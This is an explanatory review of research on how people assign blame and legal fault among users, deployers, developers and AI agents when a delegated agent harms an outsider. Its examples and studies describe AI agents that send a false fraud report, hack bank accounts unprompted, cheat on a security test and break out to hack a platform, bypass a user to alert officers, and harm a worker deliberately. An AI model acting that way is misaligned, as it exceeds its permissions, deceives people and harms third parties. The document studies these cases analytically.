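# How people assign blame when a delegated AI agent harms third parties

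## Who can be blamed when an AI agent harms an outsider, and what does blaming them mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and acts to reach it, for example by sending messages, paying bills or changing files. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) contrast it with a program that only writes text, where a person must read the output and decide what to do with it. An agent can act without that review. When its actions harm someone who never chose to use it, people may blame the person who set the task, the companies behind the agent, the AI itself or even the person harmed. Psychologists measure how people divide that blame. Courts face the related question of who must pay.

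In an invented case, a small firm tells an AI agent to "get our overdue invoices paid by Friday". The agent sends a false fraud report to the bank of a customer who owes nothing, and she loses $100,000. Nobody at the firm had asked for a fraud report or ruled one out.

The firm is the *user*, which gives the agent its task. The *deployer* is the company that offers the agent for use and sets its standing instructions, tools and permissions. The *developer* trained the model the agent runs on. The customer is a *third party*, someone who is affected by the agent but did not choose to use it. After the loss, she is the victim.

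The deployer and developer can be the same company or two separate ones, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran a mock-jury experiment on harms involving AI, treat the split between two such companies as mainly a matter for their contract with each other. That is a fair simplification from the companies' side, but the customer didn't sign that contract, and it may still matter to her which company is liable, meaning legally bound to pay.

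People can blame the AI too, but under current law nobody can sue it because it is not a legal person, and it owns nothing to pay with. The invoice case is also relatively simple, with one agent and one message. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that spread a task over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

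### Who wrote the instructions

The firm's seven words were a small part of what steered the agent. The *specification* is everything that tells the agent what to do or not do, whoever wrote it, and it has layers.

The developer's training and rules form the bottom layer. Riedl and Desai describe two usual stages of training. The developer first adjusts the raw model on prompts paired with preferred responses, then uses a scoring system, built from human judgments or another model, to make poorly scored responses rarer. Most developers aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but these can conflict, as when a false fraud report would be dishonest but might well help the firm get paid.

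The deployer adds standing instructions and permissions on top of the training. A deployer might write "be polite and persistent with late payers" and let the agent read the ledger, send email and fill in web forms, including a bank's fraud page. The user's request comes last, and the user may never have seen the training, the deployer's instructions or the permissions.

No number of layers adds up to a complete specification. If the deployer forbids false reports to banks, the agent could still write to the customer's employer, threaten a lawsuit nobody means to bring, or post her name online as a bad debtor. Riedl and Desai argue that in a complex enough environment, listing every acceptable act or every constraint is impractical and perhaps impossible. People who delegate to other people have the same problem. An employee told to send a document overnight still has to pick the courier,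 and agency law fills the gap with what the employee reasonably understands the boss to want.

Developers try to train models to infer what users leave unsaid. Riedl and Desai expected this training to make agents with harmless goals increasingly unlikely to choose overtly harmful plans. That expectation now looks optimistic. Farrar reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform.

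A gap in the specification therefore does not prove that anyone was careless. If someone was, the omission may be in a layer that the user could not change. The customer had no part in creating any of the layers. Riedl and Desai observe that computer scientists have mostly modelled the agent and the people who instruct it, and have paid little attention to the third parties it deals with.

### Cause, blame, punishment and payment

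"Who is responsible?" is a poor question to ask when an AI agent harms an outsider, because "responsible" can mean at least four things: that someone caused the harm, is to blame, deserves punishment or should pay. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, reports that moral psychologists have almost abandoned the word because it has too many meanings.

*Blame* is the judgment that a party deserves criticism for a harm, and people can separate it from causing the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about the two separately in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In one version of their story, a user orders an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the AI does so. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 62 for causing the losses but 47 for blame. They gave the user an average of 82 for causing the losses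 and 87 for blame.

Punishment usually follows blame, and Malle cites studies in which the punishment people recommend depends on how much they blame the offender. But punishment is a further step, and when experiments give people a choice, many prefer to compensate the victim or voice their disapproval.

Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving without having done anything wrong. Ordinary people seem to link payment and blame more closely than this. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) split "responsible" into eight meanings and ran two surveys of about 200 people each on bail decisions by human judges and AI programs. The surveys asked separately about cause, blame and a duty to compensate the people harmed, but answers on those three tended to rise and fall together. Answers about whose task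 it was, or who had the authority and the skill for it, formed a separate cluster. Bail is an odd setting for asking about compensation, though, because participants may not have expected anyone to pay. Lima and colleagues point out that in at least 21 American states, people wrongly convicted receive nothing for their years in prison.

In the invoice case, the four judgments could easily differ. An observer might say the agent caused the loss, blame the deployer for letting it contact banks, want nobody punished, and still think the firm should pay because the agent was doing the firm's business.

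### The Path Model of Blame

Nguyen and colleagues apply the Path Model of Blame to AI cases. The model, from *A Theory of Blame* by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), describes how an observer of a harm decides who is to blame. It distinguishes blame from anger, which bad weather can provoke, and from the judgment that an act was wrong, which people often leave unexplained. Someone who blames a person owes an explanation, and the model's steps provide the grounds for it. Once an observer has noticed that an event broke a norm, the steps run as follows.

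1. *Causality.* The observer decides whether a person or group caused the event. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame.
2. *Intention.* The observer judges whether that party brought the event about on purpose. The path forks here.
3. *Reasons*, if it was on purpose. Self-defence can reduce blame almost to nothing, while greed or revenge increases it.
4. *Obligation to prevent*, if it was not on purpose. The observer considers whether the party should have prevented the event, given its role, its relationship to the victim or the circumstances.
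5. *Capacity to prevent*, also if it was not on purpose. The observer considers whether the party could have foreseen the event and stopped it.

People blame a party for an unintended harm only if they believe it had both an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Malle and colleagues found plenty of evidence that capacity matters but little direct evidence on obligation, because most experiments used stories in which the obligation was not in doubt. With AI agents, the obligation is often in dispute, as in the invoice case.

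| Party | Caused it? | On purpose? | Should have prevented it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the firm) | Yes, by setting the task | No | Arguably, since it was collecting its own debts | Yes, if the product let it approve messages first |
| Deployer | Yes, by giving the agent the means | No | Probably, since it set the permissions | Yes, by blocking or holding such reports |
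| Developer | Yes, more remotely | No | Arguably, since it trained the model to be honest | In part, since training lowers the risk without removing it |
| AI agent | Yes, directly | Observers will differ | Observers will differ | Yes, in the sense that other means were open to it |
| Customer | No | – | – | – |

The AI's row is hard to fill in. An observer who thinks the agent sent the report on purpose will consider its reason, a Friday deadline, and find that it doesn't justify the act. Another observer will refuse to judge the agent at all. Malle and colleagues treat a party as a candidate for blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them, and people disagree about whether an AI does that.

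For the customer, the path ends at the first step, which sets her apart from the victim in the closest case anyone has tested. In that story, by Nguyen and colleagues, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent deletes the neighbour's business records, at a cost of 100,000 dollars. But the neighbour had set up the shared account, promised to manage it and ignored two emails recommending backups. In the story, the restaurant owner also had no obligation to check whose data were on the server. In all four of the experiment's stories, the victim helps cause the loss, so the blame participants put on those victims is a poor guide to how they would treat someone who had done nothing.

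Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts the division of fault. It predicted fairly well which party would get more fault, but poorly how much each would get. They reduced the model's steps to yes-or-no questions and compared pairs of parties that a participant thought had caused the harm unintentionally. When one party had more of the two remaining factors, obligation and capacity, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% if the same numbers were shuffled at random. When the answers were identical for both parties, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling.

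Some psychologists doubt that the steps run in this order. Mark Alicke proposed that people react to the event first and then judge cause and intention in ways that confirm their reaction. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, Spellman argues that blame and causal reasoning may repeatedly shape each other. Malle considers the evidence for Alicke's view indirect and indecisive. The mock-jury results are compatible with either side, since a participant who had already reacted against the deployer could have answered the yes-or-no questions to match. If the reaction comes first, a deployer that shows it could not have foreseen the fraud report will persuade fewer people than the Path Model implies.

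### How experimenters measure blame

Some experimenters ask participants to rate each party's blame separately. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, a user asks an AI to generate money and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. The two ratings can total more than 100 because a participant may think that both parties deserve a good deal of criticism.

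Other experimenters ask for *fault shares*, percentages that must add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans divide fault this way after a short training in what counts as fault in law. The task resembles a jury's, and in a real case the shares help determine how much each party pays. But shares give only proportions, so an even split between firm and deployer could mean that both made small lapses or that both were reckless. Shares can also change without any change of opinion. If someone gives the firm 30, the deployer 50 and the AI 20, and must then leave the AI out, keeping the other two in the same proportion raises the firm to 37.5 and the deployer to 62.5.

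A few experimenters use real money. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants at a German university solve puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or those of a human or machine delegate would determine another person's pay. That person could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth 4 euros. Feier and colleagues use these adjustments, which measure punishment, as a stand-in for blame. Only the chooser could gain or lose money from them. Even after failures the average adjustment was a small reward, so "less punishment" here means a somewhat larger reward. Malle worries about money games more generally, because people punish when they have no other way to show disapproval, and punish less when they can simply say what they think.

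One measure can't be reliably converted into another. Ratings of 78 and 45 would make shares of about 63 and 37, but no participant made that division, and someone who had to might have chosen differently, because every point given to the AI would have been taken from the user. The three measures also capture different judgments (moral blame, legal fault and willingness to punish). Readers can therefore compare the direction of an effect across experiments, such as whether a clearer instruction moved blame towards the user, but not its size.

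### What a negligence claim requires

A negligence claim is more like ordinary blame than the other ways the customer might recover her money. In American law, she would generally have to prove five things against the firm, the deployer or the developer.

- *Duty*: the defendant had a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in her position.
- *Breach*: it fell short of that care. A reasonably careful company in its place would not, for instance, have let an agent report people for fraud with no human check.
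- *Causation*: without that failure she would probably not have lost the money.
- *Foreseeability*: her loss was the kind of harm that such a failure could be expected to produce.
- *Damage*: she suffered a real loss, here the 100,000 dollars.

Nguyen and colleagues taught participants the middle three using the example of a surgeon who does not wash his hands. A careful surgeon would have washed them, washing them would have prevented the infection that killed the patient, and infection is a predictable result of not washing.

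The negligence test that Nguyen and colleagues taught clearly overlaps with the Path Model, and Malle and colleagues themselves describe the capacity to foresee a harm as the basis of negligence. But an observer deciding whether to blame the firm may excuse it because its owner knows nothing about software, while the negligence test depends on what a reasonable observer could foresee about that kind of conduct, whatever the owner knew. The customer also cannot bring the claim against the AI. Even if the false report looks deliberate, she has to trace it to a lack of care by a person or a company.

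## How does blame change with what the user told the agent to do?

People blame a user much less when the user sets a goal and an AI agent commits a crime to reach it than when the user orders the crime. The main evidence is five studies by Carro and Lagnado, which share one basic story. Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, and either he or the AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions. Neither the bank nor its clients did anything to cause the hack, so they are more like the customer in the invoice case than the neighbour who ignored two emails about backups.

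The participants were British and American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party. Studies 2 to 5 had about 160 participants each, and each person read one version of the story.

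### An order, a goal or no request at all

In Study 1, Brown only asks the AI to "generate money quickly". The AI received 78 for blame and the user 45.

Study 2 compared three versions in which Brown either orders the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, gives it only the goal of making money, or asks for nothing. In the third version, he tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI starts to gather money as a source of influence.

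| What Brown did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | How well the user could foresee the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | 82 |
| Set only the goal | 50 | 74 | 42 |
| Asked for nothing | 49 | 73 | 41 |

People blamed the user 37 points less when the user hadn't given the order. Removing the goal as well made no detectable difference, although Carro and Lagnado had expected blame to keep shifting from the user to the AI. With just over 50 people reading each version, the researchers could have missed a further drop of about ten points, but probably not one as large as the first.

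Surprisingly, the user who asked for nothing still got an average blame rating of 49 out of 100. He wanted money for a campaign in all three versions and was the only human in the story, so participants may have had no better candidate. They also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was 35 for this user. An even spread of answers from 0 to 100 would give about 29, so many participants must have chosen ratings near one end of the scale or the other, and it's possible that very few thought he deserved half the maximum blame.

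The three versions also differ in more than Brown's request. Only the version with the order calls him "a malicious user". The goal-only version describes his request as vague, states that he never asked for a crime and adds that the AI "took the initiative". Participants given this version therefore read much of the case for blaming the AI before assigning blame. More neutral wording would probably have narrowed the 37-point gap, but it is unlikely to have eliminated it.

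### Swapping the human and the AI

Study 3 reversed the roles. An AI tells Brown either to hack the bank or just to generate money quickly, and Brown hacks the bank either way. The table shows these results beside those of Study 2, with each row comparing a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role in the story | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
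| Hacks the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Sets only the goal | 50 | 26 |
| Receives only a goal and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human gets more blame than the AI in every role, and the gap is widest, at 40 points, when they obey an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people can refuse an order, so a person who obeys probably shares the aim behind it. An AI that obeys looks more like a mechanism for carrying out someone else's wish.

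An earlier experiment about two humans helps show where the gap comes from. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 British participants a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman, who dies. Participants' blame ratings averaged 91 for Ben and 83 for Adam. This small difference did not appear in a second experiment with 99 people, but it was reliable when Cheung and colleagues pooled the two samples.

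Adam, who ordered a person to kill, received a blame rating of 83, close to the 87 that Brown received for ordering an AI to hack a bank. Ben, who carried out the killing, received 91, far more than the AI's 47. A killing and a theft are too different for exact comparisons, but the rough pattern suggests that a user who orders a crime gets about as much blame whether the order goes to an AI or a person. An AI that carries out the order gets much less blame than a person who does.

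Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference between humans and machines. In the three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine, to the same degree. The researchers think people hold machines to human standards when they see the machines as acting autonomously. That could explain why an AI following orders is blamed less than a human in Carro and Lagnado's story. It doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the AI chooses the crime itself and still gets 20 points less blame than a human who does the same.

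### Adding a developer

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the goal-only version, the developer had not tested enough, and experts say it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests.

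| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User sets only the goal, developer did not test enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the user who ordered the crime about as much when the developer had failed (88) as in Study 2 (87). They blamed the user who gave only a goal less than in Study 2 (36 versus 50). In the goal-only version, they blamed the developer even more than the AI, although the AI had chosen to hack the bank and the developer had not wanted it to.

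The developer's high rating is fairly solid evidence because the same people rated all three parties. The fall in the user's blame is much weaker evidence because Carro and Lagnado recruited separate samples for Studies 2 and 4, and the stories differed. Study 2 included Brown's plan to fund a political campaign, which Study 4 left out. Study 1 also left it out, so it is the closer comparison. The goal-only user's blame was 45 there, which makes the fall nine points. Carro and Lagnado's own analysis, which used Study 2 as the baseline, also found no reliable sign that adding the developer affected the user's blame more than the AI's.

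In both versions, the developer did something wrong, so the study can't separate the effect of mentioning a developer from the effect of mentioning a careless one. If the developer had tested thoroughly and found nothing, participants might have blamed the user as much as before. The story also has no separate deployer, so the study doesn't show how participants would have divided blame between the company that trained the model and the one that gave it internet access.

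The goal-only version contains the closest thing to user carelessness in any of the five studies. Brown makes his request and goes grocery shopping. The developer says it expects users to watch the AI continuously, and that this might have caught the hacking in time. Yet participants blamed him less than in Studies 1 and 2, where the goal-only story never mentions supervision. They may have thought it unreasonable to expect a user to watch a product meant to save work, especially as the expectation came from the developer. Carro and Lagnado also treat the user in this version as having broken no norm. Alternatively, the shopping trip may have raised his blame while the developer's failure lowered it by more. The study can't separate these effects because the two facts always appear together.

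Participants who read about the user ordering the crime blamed him more than the developer, even though they thought he mattered less to the outcome. They put the chance that the losses would have happened anyway at 59 out of 100 without the user and 29 out of 100 without the developer. This fits badly with the idea that people blame whoever made the difference. In a negligence claim, the estimate for the user would be a serious problem for the victim's case against him, since she generally has to prove causation.

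### Dividing the AI into parts

An AI agent usually combines a language model, which interprets the request and plans, with software that carries out the plan. Study 5 described these as separate parties, and about 80 people read each version. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 93, the language model's at 48 and the software's at 50. When he set only the goal, they rated his blame at 28, the model's at 70 and the software's at 79.

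Brown's request in the goal-only version is the same as in Studies 1 and 2, where he received blame ratings of 45 and 50. His blame fell in Study 5, even though nothing in that study makes him more careful or better informed. This time, the comparison with Study 2 did show a different effect on the user than on the AI. The two parts of the AI averaged 75, almost exactly the rating the undivided AI had received.

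Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants blamed the user less because they spread responsibility over more parties. But participants were free to give every party 100, and the AI's blame did not shrink when it was spread over two parts. A simpler possibility is that the longer description puts more machine decisions between Brown's request and the theft. The model interprets, plans and directs, then the tool steals the passwords and moves the money, so his request may seem distant from the theft.

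The samples were again separate, and the campaign was again missing from the story, so the fall is better measured from 45 than from 50, which still leaves a drop of 17 points. If the effect is real, it is awkward for trials, because experts would probably have to explain how the agent works, and the explanation alone might help the user's case.

### Intention, autonomy and control

Carro and Lagnado explain their results by what each party intended, how autonomously it acted and how much control it had. In the study's stories, these factors usually change together. A user who sets only a goal, instead of ordering the hacking, doesn't intend the hacking and also leaves the AI free to choose the means.

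The user's intention best explains the results of Study 2. Participants blamed him heavily in the version where he wanted the crime, and moderately and equally in the two where he didn't. Cheung and colleagues found a similar pattern with only humans involved. Their third experiment varied whether Adam and Ben wanted the woman to die. Participants judged Adam less harshly if he had not wanted her death, whatever Ben intended, but they did not do the same for Ben. Not intending the harm seems to reduce blame most for the person who gives the instruction, so the goal-only user's lower blame may have little to do with AI.

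Autonomy explains Study 2 less well. An AI that sets its own goal is more autonomous than one that only chooses the means, yet the user's blame did not fall any further and the AI's did not rise. Autonomy better explains why an AI that follows orders gets so much less blame than a human who does. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from four experiments with 1,801 participants on mistakes in AI-assisted lending. Participants held the human more responsible when their teammate was an AI. Unlike Brown, however, a loan officer who works alongside an AI takes part in the decision himself.

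Neither explanation covers the developer in Study 4, which intended no harm and left the AI to act. Participants could still blame it for breaking a norm, by ignoring test results or testing too little. They also thought it could have foreseen the losses, rating this at 81 out of 100 when it had seen the warning signs and 62 when it had not looked for them. The goal-only user in the same study was rated 25. The importance of foresight is an older finding, which *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) explored in chains of events without AI. The Path Model would predict the same pattern.

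Control is harder to assess because Carro and Lagnado did not measure it. They infer it from the stories, using Alicke's distinction between acting freely, contributing directly to the outcome, and wanting and foreseeing it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which analysed the reasons participants gave for their blame ratings, offers some support. Ratings for developers depended partly on whether participants thought the developers controlled the system's decision through its programming. But people who already blame the developer may look for reasons to justify it, and control over the program is an obvious one.

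In these studies, distance from the harm did not reliably reduce blame. The developer was furthest from the theft in Study 4 but received the most blame in the goal-only version. Cheung and colleagues tested distance directly by changing how the woman died. In the changed version, she survives Ben's attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later causes a fatal fall down a flight of stairs. Participants saw both men as less of a cause of her death and less deserving of punishment, but did not blame them reliably less.

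One of Carro and Lagnado's results suggests that people assign more blame to whatever is closest to the harm. In the goal-only version of Study 5, participants gave the acting tool a blame rating of 79 and the language model 70, although the model had directed the tool to hack the bank. This makes little sense if blame goes to whoever formed the plan. Perhaps participants blamed the tool more because it took the money.

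When people judge who caused an outcome, a broken rule can matter more than who acted last. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, described two employees whose computer system does something unexpected whenever both are logged in. When the employees logged in at different times and neither broke a rule, between 40% and 48% of participants named only the later one as the cause, and most of the rest named both. This preference for the later person almost disappeared when the earlier one had broken a rule and the later one had not.

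The rule that Reuter and colleagues used set different login hours so that someone was always free to answer the phone, and had no connection with the accident. People may therefore see a user who broke a minor condition of service before an agent caused harm as more of a cause, even if keeping to the condition would have changed nothing. But the participants were naming a cause, and they might have been more careful about assigning blame.

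### How much the user said, and how carefully

The five studies vary how much of the plan came from the user, but not how carefully the user wrote the request. Going from "generate money quickly" to an order to break into a bank makes the request more specific, but it also makes it criminal. Brown never tells the AI to stay within the law, and no version has the AI ignore an instruction from him to avoid bank accounts. A user who set sensible limits would have specified more than the goal-only user but would presumably deserve less blame, which is the opposite of the trend in Study 2. The results therefore don't show that users generally get more blame for giving more specific instructions.

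The question is also easier than it would often be, because the harm is plainly criminal and hardly anyone thinks a request to make money quickly permits theft. Requests can be ambiguous in more ordinary ways. Suppose the firm in the invoice case asks its agent to contact "everyone who owes us money", and the ledger wrongly lists a customer who has already paid. The agent sends her a dozen stern reminders and copies in her business partner. Participants might blame the firm for the bad ledger, the deployer for letting the agent copy in outsiders, or the agent for not checking. We can't predict from Carro and Lagnado's averages which they would choose.

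There appears to be no experiment that keeps the user's goal the same while varying how vague the request is, whether the user ignored a warning, or whether the user left out an obvious limit. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a mock-jury experiment, includes warnings as one reason why a party should have prevented the harm, but its four stories were not designed to isolate the effect of warnings. Users can also be vague on purpose. Neuroscience News reports an experiment in which over 84% of people cheated when they only had to set a goal for a machine. An observer who suspects that a user was deliberately vague may see the request as a sign of bad intent.

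The closest evidence on careless instructions comes from interviews. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaves badly, for example by insulting someone who needs encouragement. For each conversation, some of them also found fault with the user. People who knew more about AI often pointed to poor prompting, and one complained that "the person did not give clear parameters". Others asked why the user hadn't walked away or tried another model, and some held the programmer responsible for anything the AI did.

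These remarks show that the idea of a bad specification comes naturally to people, at least when they see the conversation. But we can't tell from them how much a bad specification would shift blame when the agent harms an outsider, because most of the conversations concern trouble for the user, who could have rephrased the request or closed the window. The customer in the invoice case could do neither, and an observer who thinks the firm got what it asked for may judge the harm to her quite differently.

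Some participants also complained about an AI doing more than the user wanted. In one conversation, a user asks for a weather analysis before a military operation, and the AI bypasses the user and sends its advice to senior officers. Twenty of the 28 called this bad behaviour, most often because the AI had acted without permission or gone beyond the request. Five had mixed feelings, generally because the AI seemed to be protecting people. When another AI locked a worker out of leisure activities to meet a deadline, several participants wanted to know whether the worker or a manager had asked for that.

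A vague request does not always count against the user. In a conversation about planning a holiday in Hawaii, a chatbot invents a hotel inside a volcano and a species of flying dog. Some of the people Banks interviewed recognised that the prompt was vague, but criticised the chatbot for not following up on it properly.

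## Do people blame the AI itself, and does that let the humans off?

People blame AI systems for harm, though usually less than they blame the humans and companies behind them. It is less clear whether blaming the AI reduces the blame on the humans. Suppose an observer of the invoice case blames the firm a little and the deployer a lot, and then learns that the agent had worked out that the fraud report was false before sending it. If the total blame is fixed, any blame the observer gives the agent must be taken from the firm and the deployer. If the total can grow, the observer can blame the agent too without blaming the other two any less. The total often grows when all the wrongdoers are human. For example, three people who rob a shop together don't each get a third of the blame that a lone robber would.

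A drop in blame for the humans would not prove that the total amount of blame is fixed. Observers might excuse the firm because it couldn't have foreseen a deliberate lie, regardless of how much they blame the agent. The most useful experiments therefore vary how the AI comes across while keeping the humans' conduct the same.

### Giving the AI a name and a dog

Psychologists use the term *mind perception* for how people credit other beings with minds. They usually divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews earlier findings that people see moderate agency and little experience in AI. It also describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which a human, a company or a robot chooses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants blamed the robot, but less than they blamed a human or company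 that made the same choice.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame humans less when they see more of a mind in an AI. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories modelled on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling a user's Black friends as gorillas. They divided 100 points of responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer got 40, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. For each one-point increase in their rating of the AI's mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the AI about four more points of responsibility and the company about three fewer. Because the total was fixed, any extra points for the AI had to come from the other parties, so the study could show only which of them lost points.

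The second study removed the fixed total and had its 163 participants rate each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Some read about Tay, an AI that decides who gets a vaccine first, described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favourite film. Others read about the same program without the biography. The AI was rated 3.0 with the biography and 2.4 without it, the company 6.0 and 5.6, and the programmer 6.1 and 5.8. The small increases for the company and the programmer could be due to chance, but there is no sign that giving the AI a personality reduced the blame on them.

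The third study, in which an AI shows violent videos to a three-year-old, went back to a fixed total of points. When the AI was called Tony and liked playing the guitar, the 101 participants gave it 10 points instead of 6, and the company 23 instead of 29. The evidence for both differences is weak, because Joo used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and neither difference would have passed the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

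In the two studies where participants divided a fixed total of blame, they blamed the company less when the AI seemed to have more of a mind. This didn't happen in the third study, where participants rated each party separately. The rating method may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also used different stories and the third explained each party's role more fully.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) used separate ratings throughout and changed much less between conditions. In its first study, 145 people each read eight short accident reports, including one about a car-plant worker whose shoulder is impaled on a metal rod. For each participant, half the reports involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", with otherwise identical wording. Participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines on a 7-point scale, but blamed the manager in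 charge of safety almost the same amount either way. The margin of error for the manager ran from 0.08 points less blame to 0.15 points more, so it's very unlikely that the robot's extra blame came out of the manager's.

In their third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot that opens fire during a raid, and a civilian girl dies. A more sophisticated robot got a blame rating of 3.5 and a simpler one 3.0. The commanding officer got 5.0 with either robot. The operator got 4.7 with the sophisticated robot and 4.9 with the simpler one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could have missed a drop in blame for the humans of less than about half a point, so it is weaker evidence than the accident reports.

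These two studies are the best evidence that people can blame an AI without blaming the humans any less. But the accident reports came with a statement that the manager was directly responsible for employees' safety, so participants didn't have to decide whether the manager had that duty. If a firm had merely bought an AI agent, people who blamed the agent might blame the firm less.

### A robot that hurts someone on purpose

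In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022), American participants read about George, a factory robot, and Lucy, who maintains the machines. The experiments varied whether George malfunctioned or acted deliberately, having learned that he works faster without Lucy. He kills her in the first experiment (276 people, including a group who read a neutral version) and cuts her in the second (186). In the third (151), he ignores her commands and costs the company a fifth of its quarterly profit. Participants rated the AI, the company and the developers separately on a 7-point measure that combined blame, condemnation and punishment.

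| What George did | AI | Company | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed Lucy by accident | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Killed Lucy on purpose | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Cut Lucy by accident | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Cut Lucy on purpose | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Caused losses by accident | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Caused losses on purpose | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The developers got the most blame and the AI the least in every version. When George acted on purpose rather than malfunctioning, he got much more blame, but the developers and the company did not reliably get less. In the second and third experiments, they got more. Perhaps participants thought that a robot that decides to injure someone must be worse designed than one that malfunctions. The wording may also have contributed in the second experiment, where participants thought the deliberate cut was somewhat more serious.

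Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also found that people who blamed George more did not tend to blame the humans less. The correlations between blame for the AI and blame for the company or developers ranged from about zero in the first experiment to 0.29 in the third. These correlations are weaker evidence than the averages, because some people rate everyone harshly, which could hide a trade-off. None of the experiments asked about a user, so they don't show whether blaming George would reduce blame for the person who set the task.

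The studies disagree about which part of an apparent mind attracts blame. Dawtry and Callan found that agency explained the extra blame for robots, while experience explained none of it. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found the reverse. One reason may be that Dawtry and Callan's participants thought robots and machines alike had almost no feelings, so perceived feelings varied too little to explain the difference in blame. It's also possible, as Sullivan and Fosso Wamba accept, that people were angry with George first and credited him with more of an inner life because they were angry.

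*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), a study of blame for wrong AI classifications in high-risk decisions, offers a way to connect mind perception with the Path Model. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had an obligation to prevent the error and the capacity to do so. Seeing a mind in the AI was linked to blame only indirectly. On this account, a name and a hobby affect blame by making an AI seem more obliged and able to prevent errors.

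### When a human and an AI act together

A driver with an AI assistant differs from a manager or a developer because the driver and the assistant both contribute directly to what the car does. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while a car with priority approaches. The driver's AI assistant, which warns by voice or by vibrating the wheel, is either active or inactive. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on separate sliders from −100 to 100.

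After a crash, participants rated the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher if it had been active, and the driver's 28 points lower, which is equivalent to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants generally described the assistant as a tool, even though they held it partly responsible.

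A follow-up with 194 people, which used a purely mechanical warning system, makes it less clear that blame moved from the driver to the AI. When the mechanical system was active, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points and the system's own rating fell by 14. Longin and colleagues conclude that only AI leads people to share out responsibility, because their main statistical model found neither fall significant. But the margin of error they report for the driver's fall runs from about 6 to 29 points, which overlaps with the margin for the fall in the AI version, 17 to 38. People may therefore hold drivers less responsible when any warning system is active, even one that takes on no blame itself. The study does show clearly that people hold an AI assistant more responsible than a mechanical one.

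Meier and colleagues found something closer to a real trade-off in blame. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, described humans and machines that act independently in driving, medicine and military operations. In the third study, the more blame one party received, the less the other did, whichever was the machine. If that pattern holds, a second human wrongdoer would reduce a person's blame as much as an AI does.

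The results may differ because the humans had different roles. Longin and colleagues and Meier and colleagues asked about people who acted alongside the AI. The managers, companies and developers in the other studies were supposed to make the robot safe, so its bad behaviour doesn't excuse them and may even count against them. If that is right, a deployer or developer escapes little blame when people blame its agent. It is less clear how this applies to users, who set the task but take no part in the act.

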